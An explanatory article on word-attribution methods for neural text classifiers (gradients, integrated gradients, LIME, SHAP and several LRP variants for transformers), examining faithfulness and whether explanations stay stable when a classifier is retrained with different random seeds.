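# Are Attribution Explanations of Text Classifiers Stable Enough to Trust?

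## What attribution explanations are and what it means for them to be stable

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or news reports and opinion columns. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which reach each decision through millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. An attribution explanation is meant to make one of these decisions understandable by giving each word in the text a score that represents how much it contributed to the classifier's output. It is usually displayed as the text with the high-scoring words shaded.

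Such lists can expose real faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. For one post, the words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer who believes the list can repair the data, but would have reason to hesitate if a second run of the method, or a retrained copy of the classifier, gave a different list. Whether the lists are stable is a separate question from whether stability would be a reason to believe them.

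### The classifier and its random seed

The classifiers in most of this research share a design. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. An encoder then processes all the embeddings together. The encoder is a large network already trained on a lot of general text, such as BERT or its relatives RoBERTa and (for French) CamemBERT. A classification head, which consists of a few new layers, turns the encoder's output into one score per category, and the classifier predicts the category with the highest score. Researchers fine-tune the network for a particular task by training it further on labelled examples.

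A single number, the random seed, fixes all the random elements of fine-tuning. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, list three: the starting weights of the classification head, the order of the training texts, and the neurons that dropout temporarily switches off during training to prevent overfitting. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different networks, and there is no way to tell a good seed from a bad one before training.

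The "large language model" in that title is CamemBERT, which has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) also use the label for RoBERTa and CamemBERT in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. The chat assistants people now associate with the term are much larger and write text instead of sorting it, so results on these encoders may not apply to them.

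### How the methods compute their scores

A linear model that adds up one weight for each word present hardly needs an explanation method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners multiply each weight by the value of its feature and inspect the products. A neural network has no fixed weight per word, so every attribution method constructs a substitute for one.

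The most direct substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a token's embedding moved very slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took its absolute value as a measure of saliency:

$$S(e) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\right|$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. This gives one number per dimension of the embedding, so researchers usually take the length of the vector to get one score per token. Li and colleagues tried the method on three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" had a high saliency for all three. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three networks showed saliency only in the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the whole sentence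 as very negative, and it classified the second clause on its own as positive. The first clause must therefore have determined the classification, even though the gradient did not show this.

Gradient times input multiplies each dimension of the gradient by the embedding's own value and adds up the products, which keeps the sign:

$$\sum_d e_d \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_d}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is good only where the function is close to a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example where it fails. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the only input and raising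 it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the small case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, and they found that 20 to 300 evenly spaced points were enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

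LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, never touches the inside of the network. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ records which words are present and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are close to the original text. The coefficients of $g$, usually limited to a handful of words, are the explanation.

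SHAP also works by leaving words out, but takes its rule from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose that the words of a text arrive one at a time in random order, and that someone notes how much the output moves when word $i$ arrives. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the word's Shapley value. With $n$ words, and $S$ standing for the words that came earlier,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

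Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among explanations that add up one score per word, only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. The scores sum to the output, an absent word gets a score of zero, and a word's score never falls when a change to the model increases that word's contribution. Computing the scores exactly requires a sum over every subset of words, and a 50-word text has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, a regression much like LIME's but with weights $\pi$ chosen so that the solution is the Shapley values. In practice, users run it on a sample of the subsets.

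The gradient methods are deterministic, so they always give the same scores for the same network and text. Integrated gradients are also deterministic once the number of steps is fixed, as is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network's layers and divides it among the words. LIME and Kernel SHAP draw random samples, so two runs on one text can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the weighting favours copies near the original.

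A deterministic method is not necessarily correct, and for non-linear functions there may be no single correct attribution. For example, the output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attribute the whole increase to $x_1$, because it is always the smaller value along the straight line between those points, while Shapley values split the increase equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, acknowledged that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

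### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility, two standards that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that a human reader finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation. The paper suggests that this may be the worst case of all.

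Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's computation would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make people better at their work does not measure faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations would reflect the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any summary of a network loses something and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

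The remaining approach is to change the text and observe the output. The leave-one-out score of a word is the change in the output when that word alone is removed or masked. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, computed it as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A negative score means that the network did better without the word. In the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90. Close agreement with leave-one-out scores is some evidence that an attribution is faithful. But the scores can miss redundant words. If either of two words is enough to secure the prediction, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

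A removal test gets around this by deleting words cumulatively, in order of their attribution scores. Deleting the most relevant words first tests whether the top-ranked words matter. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change after a few deletions. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measure the percentage of tokens they must replace with an "unknown" token before the label changes. Deleting the least relevant words first tests whether the bottom-ranked words are unimportant, in which case the prediction should stay the same through many deletions. In either order, a text with many words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because an important word is gone.

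### Stable under what?

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter is altered. The term is only meaningful for a specified kind of alteration, and researchers have tested at least four kinds.

One way to test stability is to change the text slightly without changing the prediction, for instance by replacing a word with a synonym, and check whether the explanation changes. This test assumes that a model's reasoning is similar when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions that the field relies on, mostly without stating them. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a network may still respond quite differently to two texts that look alike to a person, and then a faithful explanation has to differ too.

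One can retrain the model with another seed and compare the explanations, but this needs some care because the new model might be worse. Bogaert and colleagues call models equivalent when their accuracies do not differ significantly, and they compare explanations only on concordant texts, to which all the equivalent models give the same label. These conditions are much weaker than the one in Sundararajan and colleagues' principle of implementation invariance, under which two networks should receive identical attributions if their outputs are equal for *every* possible input. Retrained networks practically never meet that condition. Zafar and colleagues call their retrained pairs "functionally equivalent", but they report only that the two models agree on the vast majority of predictions.

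Replacing some or all of the trained weights with random numbers destroys what the network has learned, so a good explanation *should* change rather than stay the same. If a method's output doesn't change, it probably already reflected the text or the method's own rules instead of what the network had learned.

Finally, one can run a sampling method twice on the same text and model. Any difference between the two explanations is noise from the method itself.

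To say how much two explanations differ, researchers mostly use one of three measures. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. It is 1 when one list is an exact rescaling of the other and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Spearman correlation does the same with the ranks of the words, so that the size of the scores drops out. Top-k overlap looks only at the head of each list. It is normally a Jaccard similarity, the number of words common to both top-k lists divided by the number that occur in either:

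$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten words with five in common have an overlap of one third, because five of their fifteen distinct words are shared. For a set of retrained models, Loncour and colleagues correlate each model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models, then take the mean of those correlations. They call the result the mean correlation with mean explanation (MCWME).

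### Two models and one review

Suppose two linear models score the review "A superb film with a wonderful cast" for favourable sentiment. Both give zero weight to every word except "superb" and "wonderful". Model A gives these words weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so both models output 1.0.

On a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and leave-one-out all return the weights. SHAP gives nearly the same result. Lundberg and Lee show that a linear model's SHAP value for a word is the weight times the difference between the word's value and its average over the data, and for rare words that average is near zero. The attribution is therefore (0.9, 0.1) for model A and (0.1, 0.9) for model B. Each describes its own model exactly, but they disagree about which word mattered more.

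How much the two explanations disagree depends on the measure, and the choice of measure alone can determine whether explanations are reported as stable or unstable. Over the seven words of the review, the Pearson correlation between the two explanations is about 0.05, close to what unrelated lists would give. The Spearman correlation is 0.94, because the five irrelevant words tie at the bottom of both lists and only the top two words swap places. The overlap is perfect for the top two words but zero for the top word alone.

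The example is artificial, but the situation is probably common. If "superb" and "wonderful" always occurred together in the training reviews, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the data equally well, and the weights the model learned would depend on chance. Zafar and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy, where a review contains several words of praise, is one cause of the disagreements they found between retrained models, but they did not test this.

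Averaging the two explanations gives (0.5, 0.5), which is stable because averages over many such models would stay close to it, but it describes neither A nor B. Suppose that an output above 0.5 counts as favourable. Removing "superb" lowers A's output from 1.0 to 0.1 and reverses its classification, while B's output only drops to 0.9. Someone who relied on the average would wrongly expect the two words to matter equally in both models. The average describes a third model, which averages the outputs of A and B and which nobody is using.

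Averaging can also make a set of explanations look more stable than it is. If half of 100 retrained models are like A and half are like B, each explanation correlates with the mean of the other 99 at about 0.72. The MCWME is then 0.72, even though any A and any B correlate at 0.05. A middling MCWME is therefore compatible with two groups of explanations that barely correlate with each other.

The opposite failure, an explanation that is stable but worthless, is simpler to construct. A method that gives the first word of every text a score of 1 and all the other words 0 has no sampling noise, and neither retraining the model nor substituting synonyms changes its scores. It is therefore perfectly stable on three of the four tests. Only the test with randomised weights reveals the problem, because the scores should change there but stay the same.

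So stability is not sufficient for faithfulness. Across different models it is not necessary either, because a faithful method had to give different answers for A and B. This seems to conflict with another assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature but did not endorse, that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. The assumption is defensible if "the same decisions" means the same outputs on all inputs, but A and B do not meet that condition. Given a review that contains "superb" but not "wonderful", A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1. The difference between their explanations of the first review would have led a reader to expect this.

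None of this justifies instability within a single model. If two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same text and network rank different words highest, at least one ranking is wrong, because both runs estimate the same fixed quantity.

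## How LRP divides a prediction among words, and what analysis of its rules shows

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has no sampling noise of this kind, but its scores depend on the rules used to pass the output score back through the network layer by layer. Researchers have written several sets of rules for the same kind of network, and all of them are called LRP.

Bach and colleagues designed LRP in 2015 to compute how much individual pixels contributed to an image classifier's prediction, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). Adapting it to text classifiers was easy for some layers and difficult for others.

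### From the output score back to the words

LRP starts with the network's score for one class and treats it as a fixed amount of "relevance". It divides this amount among the neurons of the last layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and continues until it reaches the token embeddings. Adding up the shares of all the dimensions of an embedding gives one score for the token. The total has to stay the same at every layer, a requirement known as conservation:

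$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = f(x)$$

Conservation means that the words' relevance scores add up to the model's output. If the output is 6 and a word has a relevance of 3, the word accounts for half of the output. But conservation says very little about how to divide the output among the words, because a method that assigned all 6 to the first word would also conserve relevance. The division depends on the rule LRP uses to split each neuron's relevance among its inputs.

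For linear layers, text researchers mostly use the epsilon rule, which Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe as working well in language processing. A neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and each input $i$ receives a share of its relevance in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

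A small example network has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron computes $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$ and the second computes $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$. Both values then pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so leaves these two unchanged. The output is the first neuron's value plus twice the second's, which is 6.

When LRP works backwards with $\epsilon = 0$, the first hidden neuron receives a relevance of 4 and the second receives 2. The ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. The first neuron's 4 divides into 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The second neuron's 2 divides into 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, since $x_2$ lowered that neuron's value. The final scores are 7 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, which add up to 6.

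Gradient times input also gives 7 and −1 here. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient times input can be written as a propagation rule, and in a network this simple the two rules give the same scores. Leave-one-out gives 5 and −1. Setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the second hidden neuron to −1, but the ReLU keeps it at zero, so the output falls by 5 rather than 7. In a purely linear network, LRP and leave-one-out would give the same scores.

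Two details of the formula make conservation approximate in practice. One is the bias $b_j$, a constant that the network adds regardless of its input. If the first hidden neuron had a bias of 1, the output would be 7, but the inputs would receive a total of only 6, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. Arras and colleagues point out that the words' scores add up exactly to the output only if every bias in the model is zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to check that the software is correct.

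The rule also includes $\epsilon$, a small number that prevents division by values near zero. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which still uses this rule, explains that relevance becomes unstable when the denominator approaches zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.999 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. Without $\epsilon$, they would receive 5,000 and −4,999. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they receive about 49.5 and −49.5, but 99% of the neuron's relevance is lost to $\epsilon$. Usually $\epsilon$ is far smaller, and so is the loss.

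### What attention adds

BERT and its relatives are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention, which lets each token take in information from the others. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's embedding: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key to get a table of attention weights, then gives each token a weighted sum of the values:

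$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. A word can influence the result through its value, which is part of the sum, and through its query and key, which help determine how much weight all the values get. For example, the word "not" might matter mainly because it changes how much weight goes to the word after it. The epsilon rule doesn't cover the softmax or products in which both factors depend on the words.

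Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale a vector by its own standard deviation. These cause a surprising amount of trouble for gradient times input. If one doubles every number in the vector, the rescaled result hardly changes, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. Ali and colleagues derive the consequence for the total relevance before and after the layer:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

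Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant in the normalisation layer. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, the layer passes on about a millionth of the relevance.

**CP-LRP.** Ali and colleagues' solution, which later papers call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), is to treat two quantities as constants while computing the explanation. Fixing the standard deviation makes normalisation linear. Fixing the attention weights sends all the relevance through the values and none through the queries and keys. A programmer only has to block the gradient at these two places and then run gradient times input.

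They tested the scores by starting with a text made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restoring the real ones, most relevant first. A better explanation should bring back the correct prediction sooner. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the average probability of the correct class was 0.908 for CP-LRP, 0.847 for gradient times input and 0.664 for a random order. Nearly all of the gain came from the normalisation rule, which scored 0.907 without the attention rule. On IMDB, which contains full-length reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input (0.911 against 0.920), but the two rules together did best, at 0.939.

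**AttnLRP.** Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the same normalisation rule but let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. Whenever two quantities are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. The half that goes to the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax, for which they derive a rule from a first-order approximation:

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

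where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax and $s_i$ the corresponding output. This step does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss on the ground that a softmax over $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ everywhere even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a built-in bias, and a bias may absorb relevance.

One comparison of the methods used IMDB and LLaMa 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It measured the area between two removal curves, one for deleting the least relevant tokens first and one for deleting the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12, while a random order scored close to zero.

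**Chefer's version.** Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, use LRP as one ingredient of a different procedure. They propagate relevance $R$ back to the attention weights of each block $b$ of the network, multiply it by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights, discard the negative products and average over the parallel attention "heads". Then they multiply the resulting tables together across all the blocks:

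$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the connections that carry each token's vector past the attention layer unchanged. The explanation is the row of $C$ for the special token that BERT uses for classification.

Chefer and colleagues found that ordinary propagation could fail badly at those bypass connections. If the two branches carry 1,000 and −999 and their sum has a relevance of 1, the branches receive relevances of 1,000 and −999. These add up to 1, as conservation requires, but they are useless as an explanation. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance after such steps so that the total is still correct and neither branch receives more than the total.

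The rescaling keeps the intermediate relevance under control, but the final scores are no longer shares of the output, because nothing makes them add up to it. The scores also cannot be negative, so the method cannot show that a word counted against the predicted class. Achtibat and colleagues describe the result as closer to an average of squared relevance than to relevance as LRP and SHAP define it. They also report that when Chefer and colleagues extended the approach to other architectures later in 2021, using gradients alone, without LRP, made the explanations more faithful in some layers.

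The retraining studies by Bogaert and colleagues and by Loncour and colleagues use Chefer's version but call it simply "LRP". Results for that version may not hold for CP-LRP or AttnLRP, and a good score for AttnLRP is not evidence in favour of Chefer's version.

### The case for using LRP

Part of LRP's appeal is practical, since it is deterministic and needs little computation. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds for a CP-LRP explanation on SST-2, half the time the model took to make the prediction. A method that removes one token at a time has to run the model once per token. Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their tests on language models because it would have needed too much computation. Integrated gradients need many gradient computations per text. They also need a baseline, and Arras and colleagues object that a user who doesn't know the right explanation can't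 tell which baseline is best.

LRP also assigns relevance to every neuron between the input and the output. Achtibat and colleagues used these relevance scores to find a neuron in a small language model that responded to texts about cold. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model had predicted "Arctic". When they switched that neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. So the neurons they found through relevance scores did affect the output, at least in this example.

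The retraining studies treated LRP as faithful enough for their purposes, citing *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a 2024 survey by Lyu and colleagues. But a judgement about LRP as a family is hard to apply to one version of it, and there is little direct evidence that Chefer's version is faithful on text. Chefer and colleagues ran their removal tests on images. Their test on text measured how well the top-scoring words matched passages that people had marked as reasons for a film review's rating. Their method did better on this test than raw attention or earlier forms of LRP, but agreement with human readers measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg object to using it as evidence of faithfulness. Achtibat and colleagues excluded Chefer's propagation rules from their comparison because of numerical instability, and Arras and colleagues left them out for similar reasons.

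### The same function with different scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct criticism of the rules themselves. It shows, with an example that needs only arithmetic, that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the principle that the same function should always get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that older forms of LRP violate this principle when a network's ReLUs are rearranged.

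The function $x_1x_2x_3$ outputs 24 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4. If a program computes it as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the last step multiplies 6 by 4, and the rule gives each factor half of the relevance, 12. The rule then splits the 12 for $2 \times 3$ equally, so the three inputs score (6, 6, 12). If the program computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ instead, they score (12, 6, 6). Grouping the multiplications differently therefore swaps the scores of the first and third inputs.

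Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, which depend only on the function, but they apply it to one multiplication at a time. Each step is therefore fair by Shapley's standard, but the resulting division of the whole product is not. Applied to all three factors at once, their rule gives 8 to each, which is also the Shapley value when a missing input counts as zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also give 8 to each.

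You et al. then looked for the effect in trained networks. They built two small attention networks without a softmax to classify images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Without the softmax, the product $QK^\top V$ can be computed as $(QK^\top)V$ or as $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. The two networks shared all their weights and differed only in this order, so both were right 85% of the time. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical explanations for the two networks, while the AttnLRP explanations correlated at 0.79.

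It is less clear how much this should worry someone who explains text classifiers. The networks in the experiment were tiny and worked on images. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, which prevents regrouping them, and You and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct test. The risk is probably greater for software that applies LRP automatically to whatever operations a program contains. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes such a system, which moves backwards through the network's graph of elementary computations and redistributes relevance at each one. If its rules split products equally, two ways of writing the same function could produce different scores.

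A person who reads a score of 12 for one word and 6 for another will conclude that the first word mattered more, but in this example the difference comes entirely from the brackets. This misleads readers, even if one could argue that a faithful explanation should reflect how the model computed its answer, including the order of the steps. The flaw cannot explain differences between retrained classifiers, because they run the same code with different weights.

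Passing the invariance test also does not prove that a method is faithful. In the digit experiment, integrated gradients passed perfectly but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. AttnLRP's correlations were 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

### Which reference to believe

The second half of the study by You and colleagues examines real text classifiers, BERT models fine-tuned on SST and IMDB. They suspected that AttnLRP's softmax rule was a further source of error, for two reasons. First, when all the query-key scores are equal, the softmax still spreads its weight evenly, and LRP may then assign relevance to what is only the layer's default behaviour. Second, when the scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly equal, so a first-order approximation can miss how much would change if a word were removed completely.

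CP-LRP is a convenient comparison because it never sends relevance through the softmax. You et al. correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores for each text. They also ran removal tests, measuring how much higher the model's output stayed when they deleted the least relevant tokens first rather than the most relevant. One of the methods they included, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

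| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

On SST, the correlations support the suspicion about the softmax rule. To find which layers were responsible, You et al. switched from AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP's in only some of BERT's twelve layers. Switching the last six raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve did. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers.

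The IMDB results fit this account poorly, since the two methods are practically tied there. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best results, about 0.30, came from switching the first seven to nine layers. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts are more strongly correlated, which might hide the improvement. That may be right, but the evidence against the softmax rule then comes mostly from one dataset of short sentences.

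In the removal tests, AttnLRP scored better than leave-one-out, narrowly on SST and by a factor of two on IMDB. AttnLRP's correlation of 0.22 or 0.25 with leave-one-out therefore looks like a poor result if leave-one-out is treated as the truth, but not if the removal tests are the standard. By that standard, leave-one-out is the less faithful of the two methods, and the disagreement doesn't count against AttnLRP.

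Leave-one-out may be a poor reference because it tends to miss redundant words, which probably matters most in long reviews. It also doesn't follow LRP's conservation rule, which requires the scores to add up to the output. In the example of $2 \times 3 \times 4$, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 72. A method whose scores must add up to 24 cannot reproduce those scores, although it could still match their ranking.

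But the removal test doesn't settle the matter either. The lead of 0.83 over 0.78 on SST is small. On IMDB, You and colleagues deleted tokens in blocks of 16 to save time but computed leave-one-out scores for single tokens. This mismatch may have put leave-one-out at a disadvantage.

The two LRP variants did far better than integrated gradients under both references. On IMDB, the output fell further when You and colleagues started by deleting the tokens that integrated gradients ranked as least important than when they started with the supposedly most important ones, so its order was worse than the reverse. It is much less certain which LRP variant is better. CP-LRP came out ahead in the removal test on IMDB with BERT, but AttnLRP was clearly ahead on the same dataset with LLaMa 2 in Achtibat and colleagues' experiment. Arras and colleagues found that the order of the two changes between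 model families in a test with known answers.

You and colleagues suggest that one might treat a whole attention block as a single operation and propagate relevance through it in one step, but they do not offer a corrected rule. Similarly, applying the product rule to all three factors at once gives (8, 8, 8) wherever the brackets are placed. Researchers already do something similar for image networks by merging certain normalisation layers with neighbouring layers before applying LRP.

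### Relevance that belongs to a word's position

An attention layer alone does not account for word order, so it would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same collection of words. Transformers therefore add positional encodings, which are numbers that represent each token's position. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer, while LLaMa rotates the queries and keys inside every attention layer by an angle that depends on the position.

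Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that all earlier LRP rules for transformers overlook positional encoding. If the input to the first layer is a word vector $E$ plus a position vector $P$, part of the relevance belongs to $P$, and a method that reports only the part for $E$ violates conservation. In three image transformers they measured, the positional part made up 9% to 22% of all relevance.

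They also construct a small model whose decision depends only on position. The existing rules give every token a score of zero, although the model's output is not zero. The same rules could likewise fail to explain a classifier whose decision depended on whether a phrase came first or last.

For models like BERT, their correction is to apply the epsilon rule to the addition:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}, \qquad z_i = P_i + E_i$$

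For models like LLaMa, this method gives each layer's positional rotation half of the relevance that arrives at the rotated queries and keys, and collects that half separately for every layer. A token's final score combines the relevance of the word with the relevance of its position.

For BERT-like models, how serious the omission is depends on where the backward pass stops. When Ali and colleagues checked conservation, they stopped at the sum of the word and position vectors, so each token's score included its positional share and nothing was lost. However, they couldn't tell how much of the score was due to the word and how much to its position. The complaint fully applies only to software that goes one step further and discards the positional share.

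Bakish and colleagues tested their method on LLaMa 2 fine-tuned on IMDB, again by restoring tokens in order of relevance. Their method scored 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771, close to AttnLRP, even though it ignores what the words contribute directly. This suggests that the positional scores carry a lot of information about which tokens matter, although relevance reaches the rotations only through the queries and keys, which themselves depend on the words.

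The improvement also depends on how they add up relevance. They count only the positive relevance in each layer, so that negative amounts in one layer cannot cancel positive amounts in another. Without this final step, the score was 0.759, lower than AttnLRP's. They prove that relevance is conserved before this step, but once the negative amounts are dropped, the scores no longer add up to the output. As with Chefer's version, a reader also cannot see which words counted against the prediction.

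## Retraining the same classifier: how much LRP explanations change with the random seed

LRP is deterministic, so if retraining a classifier with a different seed changes the explanation of a text, the change must come from the new network. But the change alone does not show whether the two networks rely on different words or whether LRP's explanation of at least one of them is wrong.

Earlier work found similar changes in older types of network. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with ten seeds each and explained their predictions with attention weights, gradients and LIME. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds, with a similar pattern for all three methods. In one example, two sentiment classifiers labelled a text correctly and confidently, but their attention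 weights were highest on completely different words.

Madhyastha and Jain asked whether an explanation holds for only one trained network or for every network trained the same way. They thought the reasons for a decision should be roughly the same whatever the seed, so they treated differences between seeds as a fault in training. To fix this, they averaged the network's weights over all training steps, which reduced the spread in accuracy across seeds by 72% on average.

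### Two hundred classifiers for news and opinion

Bogaert and colleagues studied the same question for transformers and LRP. They used 10,000 French articles from the website of RTBF, the public broadcaster of French-speaking Belgium, half of them news and half opinion. They fine-tuned CamemBERT on 8,000 of these articles 200 times, changing only the seed. Each run takes about eight minutes on one graphics card, so all 200 would take more than a day. Accuracy on 1,000 held-out articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

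To select equivalent models, they applied a z-test to the highest accuracy $a$ and the lowest accuracy $b$ in a group:

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test articles, and a group counts as equivalent if $z$ is at most 1.96. For all 200 models, $z$ is about 5.0, so their accuracies clearly differ. For the 100 models with the closest accuracies, from 95.0% to 95.7%, $z$ is about 1.05, so they count as equivalent.

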